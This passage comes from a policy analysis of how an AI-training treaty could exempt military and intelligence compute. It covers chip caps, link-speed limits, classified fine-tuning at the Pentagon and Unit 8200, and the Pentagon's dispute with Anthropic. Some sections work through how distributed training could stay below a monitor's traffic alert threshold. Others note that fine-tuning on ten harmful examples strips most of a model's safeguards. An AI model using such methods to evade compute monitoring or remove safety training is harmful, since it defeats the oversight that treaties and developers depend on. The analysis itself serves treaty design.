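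Cyber operations are the obvious use. Anthropic at first gave Mythos to only a small number of government agencies, banks and other firms in the United States and Britain, because of its reported skill at finding software flaws and turning them into attacks. Running many copies of a model helps a great deal in this work, since an attack either succeeds or fails and a program can often check which. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten and the attempts are independent, 44 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success. The gain would be smaller in practice because the copies share blind spots, and extra attempts don't help with a problem the model can never solve. Still, a state with a very large pool of chips could get more out of a permitted model than the limit on the model's training would suggest.

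The other worry is that copies of a model could do AI research. They could write training software, design experiments and look for ways to train a better model with less computing. If they found a method ten times as efficient, the 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP that one rack performs in a year would accomplish as much as 2.3 × 10^25 did before. The copies could also produce vast amounts of step-by-step reasoning as training data, which someone could carry out of the building on a disk.

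Defenders of the exemption can reply that a ceiling on training does not limit inference anywhere else. A commercial data center could legally run millions of copies of a permitted model, and inspectors looking for forbidden training would have no reason to count them. Intelligence agencies already conduct cyber operations without a treaty that opens their offices to inspection. The same copies that look for flaws in a rival's software can also find and repair flaws in the state's own. Ideas about training, meanwhile, have to be tested at scale before anyone can rely on them. The pool could run many small experiments but no large one, so the state would have to test its discoveries in an inspected data center, where the ceiling applies.

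This reply works well if the treaty is meant only to prevent frontier-scale training. It is less convincing if the treaty is also meant to keep dangerous capabilities out of use, because then a large uninspected pool is a problem whatever it trains. The link limit would not stop copies from cooperating. If 1,240 copies shared a one-megabit link, each could still send about 50 tokens a second to copies in other racks, which is faster than it can write them. Only a cap on the number of chips would limit the number of copies. Better training methods are a more gradual threat, and the parties could respond by lowering the ceiling and the size of each pod over time.

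### What a limit on chip numbers would cost

A cap on the number of chips would affect the agencies' two main uses of AI very differently. One use is helping analysts with their questions. If 10,000 analysts each asked 20 questions a day, and each question took 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the model would have to write about 46,000 tokens a second on average. A single rack could do this under ideal conditions, with little to spare. Busy hours and imperfect software might raise the need to four racks, or 288 chips, which would cost about $14 million.

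The other use is going through everything the agencies collect. Suppose the NSA had the model read a billion intercepted messages a day and write 2,000 tokens of reasoning about each. Cankaya and colleagues assume 2,000 tokens a second per chip for a large cluster. At that rate, each chip could handle one message a second, and the task would take about 11,600 chips. The table gives the largest pool of chips that would need at least a year to reach each training ceiling, and what that pool could do if it processed only messages.

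| Training ceiling | Blackwell chips allowed | Price of the chips in racks | Messages a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 32 | $1.5 million | 2.7 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 320 | $15 million | 27 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | 32,000 | $1.5 billion | 2.7 billion |

Under the highest ceiling, the agencies could serve their analysts and read messages in bulk with chips to spare, though they could not spend anything like $4.5 billion on racks. Under the middle one, they could serve their analysts but would have little left for reading messages in bulk. The lowest would not provide enough chips even for the analysts. Isolated networks increase the number of chips needed, because each network needs its own copy of every model. An agency with three separate networks and three models of this size would need nine copies, which would take at least 54 Blackwell chips even when no one was using them.

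A treaty could combine a link limit with a looser cap on the number of chips, set to restrict inference instead of training. To limit a state to about 10,000 copies working on long tasks, the cap would be eight racks, or 576 chips. The analysts would lose nothing, but the agency could examine only about 50 million messages a day, or 5% of the billion.

It could choose that 5% with a much smaller model. On three Blackwell chips, a model with one billion weights could read all one billion messages, at 200 tokens each, and pass on the ones that looked important. Spy agencies have always had to filter what they collect, and this filter would be better than a list of keywords. However, they would lose any important messages that the small model wrongly discarded. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, finding intercepts that people had overlooked is one of the tasks for which the agencies value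 AI most.

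## Training on secret data at the Pentagon and in Israel's Unit 8200

The spy agencies want their $9 billion worth of chips to run models that commercial laboratories have already trained. Some military and intelligence organizations also want to train models themselves on secret data they cannot share. The Pentagon plans to train copies of commercial models this way, and Israel's Unit 8200 reportedly used intercepted Arabic conversations for training. These two cases are the best public evidence on whether training on secret data requires large machines.

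### The Pentagon's plan

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing an American defense official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing ways to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Commercial models already ran on classified networks and could process secret documents, but they could not be trained on them. Earlier contracts had covered only older computer vision models and commercially available data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*.

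Training a model on documents lets it use their contents without anyone first finding the right file, whereas a model that only reads a document in one user's prompt doesn't retain it for the next user. Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* suggests that a trained model could give better answers about a situation that resembles a past event the public never heard of. It would probably also learn an agency's abbreviations and report formats.

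The training would take place in a data center accredited for classified work. The Pentagon would own the data, and company employees would see it only rarely, and only with a security clearance. Before using classified data, the Pentagon planned to test how well models performed with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. Engadget expected OpenAI and xAI to be the partners, because both had recently signed agreements with the department.

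Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, pointed out that a model shared by the whole department could reveal information from training documents that a user was not cleared to read. Nobody can reliably find and remove the weights that hold a particular secret. A careful ministry would therefore train separate versions for separate groups of users, which means many small training jobs instead of one large one.

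There is no public sign that training on classified data has begun. On August 31 the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil and a version of xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil, an AI portal open to about 3 million military and civilian workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT*). Both are cleared only for sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT Mil helps with planning, logistics and paperwork. Users can also make custom versions of it. In OpenAI's commercial product, custom versions consist of stored instructions and files, and making one does not change the model's weights.

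In September Vincent described "military-tuned" models in early use at the Pentagon. The phrase may mean that the companies fine-tuned the models on military material, but it could equally mean that they changed the standing instructions, relaxed some refusals or moved an ordinary model to a secure network. Neither the Pentagon nor the companies have explained the phrase.

Companies are preparing places where classified training could happen. In July, the defense contractor Leidos and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, announced a service for training, fine-tuning and running models in data centers accredited for the most closely guarded intelligence, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos, CoreWeave Partner on Secure AI for National Security Missions*. The Next Web (2026) describes it as the technology CoreWeave rents to commercial laboratories, rebuilt to meet the rules for classified work.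 The sites would presumably have full-speed links between servers, so a treaty that limited link speeds would require changes to them.

Many practical arrangements were still unsettled on October 27, when Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, ordered a study of commercial AI and cloud services on classified networks. The study is to cover the buildings, computers and network equipment that suppliers need, and how they can access customers' data on those networks, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*.

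### Unit 8200's Arabic model

Unit 8200 intercepts communications for Israeli military intelligence. In March 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and a Hebrew-language outlet jointly reported that the unit was training a large language model on Palestinians' conversations. Three Israeli security sources confirmed that the project existed, according to +972's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*. The officer who led it, Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, had already described it in a little-noticed lecture in Tel Aviv. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the army had started using it.

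The new model was meant to answer questions about particular people from very large amounts of surveillance material. Ori Goshen, co-head of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, gave the example of asking whether two people had ever met. Some of the company's employees worked on the project as reservists. The unit was already using smaller models to transcribe and translate calls and to find people who expressed anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch objected that the unit was using the private conversations of people who were not suspected of anything to build a tool that might later cast suspicion on them. He also warned that the model's guesses could incriminate people. This danger is serious in the West Bank because, according to +972 Magazine's sources, a vague suspicion there is often enough for detention without charge.

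Unit 8200 had first tried to use OpenAI's model, but OpenAI refused to give it direct access or let it install the model on its closed network. The models then available also handled formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects, and the internet has very few transcripts of phone calls that could be used to train a model on them. The unit had a huge supply of such transcripts. One source said that even a call in which someone said they were waiting outside a school was "gold" for training, though it had no intelligence value.

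The training data came to about 100 billion words, but this figure has a single source. The Jerusalem Post and Arab News' *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like AI tool targeting Palestinians, says investigation* both take it from the same investigation. The data included phone calls and text messages, according to the Irish Examiner's *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*, a reprint of the Guardian's article.

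The figure of 100 billion words is hard to reconcile with the "millions" of conversations that +972 Magazine mentions. People say about 1,000 words in a seven-minute call, so that many words would take 100 million such calls. But surveillance was only one source of the text. Sayedoff said the unit had tried to collect all the Arabic data Israel had ever had. Much of it may have been ordinary writing.

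None of these reports names a base model or gives the size of the finished one. Sayedoff said military intelligence realized it needed to develop its own program, which could mean training a model from scratch or further training one that was free to download. The computing required therefore has to be calculated for both cases.

### Does the training fit in one pod?

Arabic usually takes more tokens per word than English, because most models' vocabularies were designed mainly around English. At two tokens per word, Unit 8200's text comes to 200 billion tokens, about 1.3% of the number Meta used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model.

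The Pentagon has not said how much classified text it would use. Ten billion tokens would be about 15 million pages. Tuning a model with 405 billion weights on that much text would take 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, at six operations per weight for each token. A pod of 128 H100s running at 40% of its top speed would finish in about 5.6 days. If the planned trial on satellite images used a million images at 1,000 tokens each, the same pod would take about 13 hours.

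The table applies the same rule to both organizations. The memory column assumes 16 bytes per weight, and the pod has about 10 terabytes of memory. The last model uses only 50 billion of its trillion weights for any one token.

| Model | Tokens | FLOP | Time on 128 H100s | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion weights | 10 billion | 2.4 × 10^22 | 5.6 days | 6.5 |
| 10 billion, from scratch | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 3 days | 0.2 |
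| 70 billion | 200 billion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 19 days | 1.1 |
| 405 billion | 200 billion | 4.9 × 10^23 | 16 weeks | 6.5 |
| 1 trillion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 9 months | 16 |
| 1 trillion, 50 billion in use | 200 billion | 6 × 10^22 | 2 weeks | 16 |

Further training on narrow material can make a model forget some of what it knew. Developers often prevent this by mixing in ordinary text. Adding as much ordinary text as there is secret text would double the training times, but every model except the trillion-weight one that uses all its weights would still take less than a year.

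The from-scratch model in the table has 10 billion weights because it follows a rule of thumb that DeepMind researchers published in 2022. They found that, for a given amount of computing, a model learns best from about 20 tokens per weight. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that a model can train on the same text about four times and benefit nearly as much as from new text. Repeating the unit's data four times could therefore support a model with 40 billion weights. Training it would take 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, or 44 days in the pod.

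One of the stronger arguments for frontier-scale machines is that some secret data is useful only in bulk during pre-training. Unit 8200's text fits this description well, since its value lay in the quantity of everyday speech. But even a very large collection of secret text is much smaller than the internet, so training on it takes correspondingly less computing. By the rule of 20 tokens per weight, one pod could train a model with about 115 billion weights on 2.3 trillion tokens in a year, more than 11 times as many tokens as the unit reportedly had.

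A larger agency might have more data. If it had 20 trillion tokens of its own, the same rule would give a model with a trillion weights. Training it would take about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, or 75 years on the pod. The same words also take more tokens as speech than as text. If all 100 billion words were speech, the recordings would last about 11 million hours. At 50 tokens a second, that is 2 trillion tokens, and training a model with 70 billion weights directly on them would take the pod more than six months. Unit 8200 already had smaller models to transcribe calls, so it could avoid most of this computation.

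The calculations also cover only the final training run. Developers make many trial runs to choose their data and settings, and some large runs fail. If the trials took ten times as much computing as the final run, the 40-billion-weight model would need well over a year in one pod. But the trials are independent, so an agency with ten pods could run them in parallel without linking the pods.

MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, has a computer with 248 H100s, a little less than two pods. MITRE (2026) lists training language models for government tasks among the computer's purposes, along with weather modeling, cybersecurity and image analysis.

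A link limit would slow the delivery of the data more than the training. At 17 bits per token, 200 billion tokens take up 425 gigabytes, which would take 39 days to enter the pod at one megabit per second, or five days at one megabyte per second. Limiting only outgoing data would remove this delay.

An inference-only chip, by contrast, would have ruled out Unit 8200's project. Newer commercial models probably handle spoken Arabic better than those of 2023, so the unit might not need its own model today. But no supplier will have the data to cover certain other rare dialects, codes and kinds of signal, and an agency that wants a model of them will have to do some training.

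### When memory runs out first

Both trillion-weight models in the table need more memory than the pod has. Each weight takes 16 bytes: two for the weight itself, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the weight, and eight for two running averages that steady the training. The pod's ten terabytes can therefore hold at most about 640 billion weights, with no room for intermediate results. A 72-chip Blackwell rack has 13.4 terabytes, which is also too little for a trillion weights.

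For many recent models, memory matters more than time. They use only a small part of their weights for each token, which reduces the arithmetic, but all the weights must be held in memory. The last model in the table needs only two weeks of computing but still does not fit in memory.

An agency could keep some of this data in the ordinary memory attached to the servers' conventional processors. A server with eight H100s often has two terabytes of this memory, so a pod of 16 servers would have about 32 terabytes. The precise copies and running averages for a trillion weights take up 12 terabytes, so they would fit there, leaving four terabytes of data on the AI chips. Moving data back and forth slows each training step, but all the traffic stays inside the pod, where no link limit applies.

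The more common solution is to leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of added ones. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the developer adds two narrow tables of numbers for each large table of weights. Multiplying the two narrow tables together gives a correction to the whole large table. A table of 16,384 by 16,384 numbers, a size found in the largest Llama 3.1 model, has 268 million entries. Two narrow tables of 16,384 by 16 have about 524,000 entries in total, or 0.2% as many.

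Only the strips need gradients, precise copies and running averages. For a trillion-weight model, they would contain about 2 billion weights and take up 32 gigabytes during training. The original weights need 2 terabytes at 16 bits each, so the total is about 2 terabytes instead of the 16 needed to train every weight, and the job would fit on 32 H100s with some room for intermediate results. The job also takes about a third less arithmetic, because frozen weights don't need the two operations, out of the usual six per weight, that work out how to change each weight. Of the other four, two run the model and two carry its errors back through the layers.

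Separate strips would also help with the problem Mehta raised. A ministry could train one set on each category of secrets and load only the sets a user is cleared for. Each set would take up about 4 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so a pod could hold dozens beside a single copy of the model. A set works only with the model it was trained for, so a ministry that changed suppliers, as the Pentagon is now doing, would have to repeat the training on its stored data.

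Small updates cannot teach a model everything. Dan Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that when they trained a model further on large amounts of programming and mathematics, it learned less with LoRA than with full training, although it also forgot less. It probably learned less because LoRA's added weights can hold only a limited amount. Experiments suggest that language models store about two bits of knowledge per weight, so 2 billion added weights would hold about half a gigabyte, whereas Unit 8200's text would come to about 25 gigabytes even at one bit per token. A small update should be enough to teach a model a ministry's terminology and report formats, but a new dialect might require full training, which a pod can do for models of up to about 640 billion weights.

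### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning is hard to classify under a cap that separates training from use, because much of it is inference. Generating an attempt takes a third as much arithmetic as learning from it, but chips do arithmetic less efficiently when generating text. If they reach 10% of their top speed when generating and 40% when learning, generation takes up 57% of the time. The share is higher when the developer discards most of the attempts.

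In a Nature article in September 2025, DeepSeek published unusually complete figures on how it turned DeepSeek-V3 into DeepSeek-R1. An experimental version, trained almost entirely by reinforcement learning, improved from solving 15.6% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition to solving 77.9%. This training took about 198 hours on 512 H800 chips. All the training for R1, including that experiment, took 147,000 chip-hours, or 5.5% of the chip-hours DeepSeek had spent pre-training V3.

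A pod of 128 H800s could supply those hours in 48 days. Memory would be tight, because 671 billion weights at 16 bytes each need 10.7 terabytes and the pod has 10.2. DeepSeek used fewer bytes per weight by storing some of the numbers less precisely, which would bring the total below the pod's limit. A defense ministry could therefore take a free model of this size and make it much better at tasks that a program can score, using one pod with no outside connection.

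Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. When Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) gave models hundreds of attempts at each problem, the original models solved at least as many problems as the versions trained with reinforcement learning, which did better only when they had a few attempts. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. But Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a small model with reinforcement learning for longer than usual and reported that it solved some puzzles the original model never solved, however many times it tried.

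The disagreement matters less to a military user than to a theorist. If a model finds a working attack on a network once in a hundred attempts, an agency has to pay for a hundred attempts, and the failures may alert the target. A model that succeeds half the time is far more useful, whether or not it had the skill before training.

More computing brings diminishing gains. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours to compare reinforcement learning methods, with up to 100,000 on one run. Scores rose along an S-shaped curve, which leveled off higher for some methods than for others. A single pod could supply 100,000 chip-hours in about 33 days.

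Leading companies now use much more computing than that. xAI said in 2025 that it had used about as much computing on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training. That would be about half of Grok 4's estimated total of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or more than 150 years in one pod. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming tool, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind its Composer 2 model came from Kimi K2.5, the open Chinese model it had started from. If Kimi took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, Cursor added about 1.8 × 10^25, which would take one pod 11 years. Cursor's share included both further ordinary training and reinforcement learning.

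Composer 2 is the better example of what a defense ministry might want, since Cursor took another developer's model and specialized it for one kind of work. A ministry that wanted the best possible model for cyber operations might do the same, and a single pod would not be enough. Many other military tasks would gain less from such specialization because their results are hard to score quickly, as with an assessment of what a foreign government will do next year.

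### Spreading the work over many pods

A limit on the speed of links between pods would stop a ministry from spreading full training over several of them. At the limit Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed, one megabyte a second, sending a trillion updated weights at 8 bits each would take more than 11 days.

Small updates change this calculation substantially. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, reported that strips only one number wide (rank 1) worked as well as full training for reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The paper attributes this to how little information each attempt provides. A model can learn something from every token of a text, but a score may only show whether an attempt was right or wrong, which is about one bit.

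Strips one number wide for a trillion-weight model have about 122 million weights, which take up 244 megabytes at 16 bits each. At one megabyte a second, a pod could send them in about four minutes, or eight if averaging the updates meant sending twice as much. At the speed worked out earlier for a model this size, writing an attempt of 20,000 tokens also takes about eight minutes. The pods could therefore exchange one set of updates while generating the next batch of attempts, so the limit would hardly slow them. If the limit were one megabit a second, the exchange would take between 33 and 65 minutes and make the run perhaps four to eight times slower. Exchanging updates less often would recover some of the lost time.

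A monitor might not raise an alarm either. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's system also alerts when more than 2 gigabytes pass between computers in an hour, but one 244-megabyte update every eight minutes comes to about 1.8 gigabytes an hour.

With a hundred pods, a ministry could in this way put about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP a year into one run. That would exceed the two lowest ceilings in the published proposals if the treaty counted generated attempts as training. The result would still be a permitted model with much better skills in some areas, without the broader knowledge that comes from larger pre-training. However, hacking is one of the areas where scoring is easy, and one of the abilities that other governments would worry about most.

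A tighter limit on outgoing data would help, since a busy Blackwell rack needs less than 3 kilobytes a second to send out its finished answers. At that rate, a 244-megabyte update that takes eight minutes to compute would take 23 hours to send. Analysts would still get their answers, but there would be no room for images, long reports or computer code in large amounts.

Other methods need almost no communication. In an evolution strategy, each copy of the model adds small random changes to its weights, attempts some tasks and reports its score. A formula generates these changes from a starting number, called a seed, so any other copy with the seed can recreate them exactly. Each pod collects all the seeds and scores and shifts its weights toward the changes that scored well. A seed and its score take perhaps 16 bytes, so a thousand such pairs would pass through a one-megabit-per-second link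 in about a tenth of a second.

Evolution strategies only run the model forward, so they would also work on many inference chips, as long as the chips allowed changes to the weights. Xin Qiu and colleagues (2025) used an evolution strategy to tune language models with up to 8 billion weights, mainly on an arithmetic puzzle, and got better results than with standard reinforcement learning. Nobody has publicly shown that the method works on models a thousand times larger, and it may need far more attempts as tasks get harder. It would be poorly suited to pre-training, because making random changes is a very inefficient way to learn from trillions of tokens.

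Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend testing whether reinforcement learning under a link limit can produce significant gains in capability, and whether LoRA could even support pre-training. Until someone runs those experiments on large models, a cautious treaty body would have to cap the number of pods as well as the links between them. A defense ministry could still adapt models to its own documents under quite a low cap, since one pod can do more than 60 jobs a year of the size in the table's first row. Among the ministry's training jobs, the cap would mainly hinder any attempt to build a leading model for cyber operations.

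## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and its dependence on commercial laboratories

A single pod can adapt a leading model to a ministry's secret data, but someone has to train that model first. In the United States, a handful of companies do this, and in 2026 the Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic, the one it relied on most. The dispute shows what a military loses when a supplier refuses its terms, and what it buys instead.

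### From main supplier to supply-chain risk

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, started using a special version, Claude Gov. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail what followed. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

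In the fall of 2025 the two sides were discussing a version for the GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept.

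Hegseth threatened either to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The supply-chain label normally applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries, and the Act is a law for compelling companies to supply what national defense needs. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI reportedly completed its own agreement for classified networks. Hegseth made the supply-chain designation formal on March 3. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Claude within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which cites a later court opinion.

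Claude was then probably the only leading language model in regular use on classified networks. The blogger thezvi wrote in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that it was the only one, and that OpenAI's and xAI's models were not ready. Vincent reported that the Pentagon's Emil Michael later called it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model". But TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* describes Claude as one of the few available, and a Pentagon official has since said that American forces used xAI's Grok in the first four days of the war in Iran. Either way, the military could not stop using Claude immediately. American commanders kept using it in Iran after the ban, including to identify targets, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

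On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements to use other companies' AI on its classified networks. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* adds Oracle.

The 180-day period ended on September 2. Eight days later, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, that Maven had moved months earlier, and that the rest would move by the end of the month. The department therefore moved most of the work in about six months, while it was at war and even though it had started with very little in reserve.

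Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled for the company. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed three major rulings in the executive's favor since 2018. The court had apparently not decided on the request by early December.

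In December 2026 the Pentagon still excluded Claude. On November 20 a television interviewer asked Michael whether the department used it at all. "Not for sort of war activities," he answered, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer does not rule out exceptions such as the NSA's use of Mythos.

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's case is mainly about authority. Elected leaders and the officials under them decide how the country fights, within the law, and they do not want a company to add its own conditions. After an early ruling, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as quoted by MeriTalk. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a vendor who can withhold or alter a critical technology creates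 a risk even if it means no harm. The institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals case.

Michael gives a more practical reason. He says Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, work that many of the Pentagon's contractors do. His description is broader than the two prohibitions in Judge Lin's account, and a military would find a ban on all weapons work much harder to accept than those two.

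Amodei told Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run lethal autonomous weapons, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Decoder gives the example of monitoring people through commercially available data. Amodei said that Anthropic had never objected to any particular military operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

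The judges disagreed about how much the government had to prove. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. She noted that Hegseth had proposed treating Claude as essential to national security just before calling it a threat, and that his department continued negotiating with the company after that. The appeals court in Washington gave the Pentagon more latitude. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory influence it through updates.

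The new suppliers' agreements reportedly include limits too. OpenAI says its agreement prohibits using its AI for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. A source told Newsmax that one company's contract calls for human oversight whenever its AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. Legal experts quoted by The Decoder doubt that such promises mean much without explicit exclusions in the contract. The Pentagon seems to have objected less to the limits themselves than to a company having final authority over them.

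The government no longer disputes the finding in the California case that Anthropic has no access to a copy of Claude once it is running on a national security network. Anthropic cannot switch the model off or directly see what the Pentagon does with it, and its restrictions exist only in the contract. A supplier in a dispute with a defense ministry can refuse to deliver its next model, but it has no technical means of taking back one it has already delivered. Under a treaty that limited training, the next model would probably be a smaller improvement, so the supplier would have less to withhold.

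### What the contracts buy

In September 2026 The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of Pentagon contract documents obtained through its lawsuit. The documents cover agreements and later amendments with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The original agreements were signed in July 2025 and were each worth up to $200 million.

Much of what the Pentagon bought was access and advice. The companies agreed to provide their best language models and to build prototype tools for uses such as intelligence, logistics and combat. They also agreed to brief officials on what future models might do, run seminars and take part in simulated crises. In return, the Pentagon could brief them on its operations and give them test questions drawn from military work.

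A February 27 amendment to OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon also provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at the headquarters that direct operations. This suggests that the Pentagon has a greater shortage of people who know how to use these models than of machines to run them on.

The documents are vaguer about adaptation. All four contracts mention "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for problems in intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. This could mean fine-tuning a copy for the Pentagon, or taking the Pentagon's complaints into account when training the company's next model for everyone. Anthropic's more specific offer included working with defense staff to fine-tune the model's outputs on the department's data, according to TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to 'Support US Warfighters'*. Either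 approach would be compatible with a capped pool, because the fine-tuning can run on the pool and the company can do the general training at its own inspected site.

The Intercept describes no order for a frontier-scale training run. But the government redacted many passages, including the descriptions of items later added to the contracts, so the redacted text could include one.

The announced price of the OpenAI agreement, $200 million, doesn't show how much computing the Pentagon bought. At $2 an hour, the rent that DeepSeek assumed, that would pay for 100 million hours on an H100. At 40% of the chip's top speed, those hours amount to about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, seven times the estimate for training GPT-4. But the money also has to cover software, engineers and everything else in the contract. HigherGov, which compiles public contract records, lists the agreement at no more than $1,999,999,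 a hundredth of the announced value. The smaller figure may be only a bookkeeping entry. If the Pentagon did spend only $2 million, all of it on computing, it bought about as much as one pod of 128 H100s performs in 11 months.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon asked OpenAI, in a clause of a contract document, for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that it rejected the clause and that the document was a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Both sides now deny that the final agreement contains the clause.

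Making a model refuse less often takes very little computing, whether or not the clause survived. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples removed most of its safeguards for less than 20 cents. Even a much more careful fine-tuning, of a model with 405 billion weights on 100 million tokens of military examples, would take one pod about 80 minutes. A ministry would need a copy of the weights and permission to change them.

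When the Pentagon lost access to Claude, it signed agreements with more companies. Its AI office, the CDAO, had already called its policy a "commercial-first approach" in July 2025. China's armed forces also get their models from companies. If commercial laboratories do the frontier-scale training, the exempted defense pool does not need to do it.

That inference assumes that the laboratories will keep selling to the military and that their training capacity counts as their own, not the military's. The second assumption came into question in June 2026 in a lawsuit about air pollution.

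### The Mississippi lawsuit

Elon Musk's xAI trains Grok in data centers on the Tennessee-Mississippi border. A lawsuit alleging that the operation is illegal and pollutes the surrounding area could shut down the Mississippi power plant that supplies the electricity. Terrill (2026) reported in *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* that the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case on national security grounds.

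Its evidence was a statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, who said that Grok had helped American forces use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in the first four days of the war in Iran. He did not explain how. He argued that losing the power plant would reduce xAI's capacity to train later versions, and that this would impair the Pentagon's ability to carry out its mission and "keep pace with adversaries".

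The statement also contains a rare figure for how much the military uses such models. Stanley put the traffic of Maven's users on the top-secret network at nearly 2 billion tokens a day, or about 23,000 a second. At Cankaya and colleagues' rate of 2,000 tokens a second per chip, 12 chips could handle that traffic. A single 72-chip rack would be enough even if the busiest hour were five times the average. Other networks and programs will add to the total, but one pod could handle Maven's traffic on this network, which is one of the military's most important uses of language models.

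Training takes far more computation than Maven's traffic does. If the model does 100 billion operations per token, as in the trillion-weight example used for the spy agencies, a year of Maven's traffic would take about 7 × 10^22 FLOP. By the outside estimate, Grok 4's training took nearly 7,000 times as much. Stanley was therefore defending xAI's capacity to make the next model, and his argument has little to do with the chips that Maven runs on.

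A government lawyer trying to win a case has a strong incentive to call a power plant indispensable, so the filing is not a considered statement of military policy. It also does not claim that the Pentagon should own the data center or keep inspectors out of it. Still, it shows how easily a state could claim in treaty negotiations that a commercial site trains models for targeting and so belongs in the exempted pool. If the other parties agreed, the pool would contain the machines that the cap is meant to exclude.

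A treaty could prevent this by admitting a building to the pool only if its machines were capped, regardless of the purpose or importance of its work. xAI's site would remain open to inspection as a training center, and the Pentagon would copy the finished weights to a capped building. Inspectors would need access to a company with military customers, which is awkward, but they would be checking the training of a general model, not its use in Iran.

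### When the ceiling also applies to laboratories

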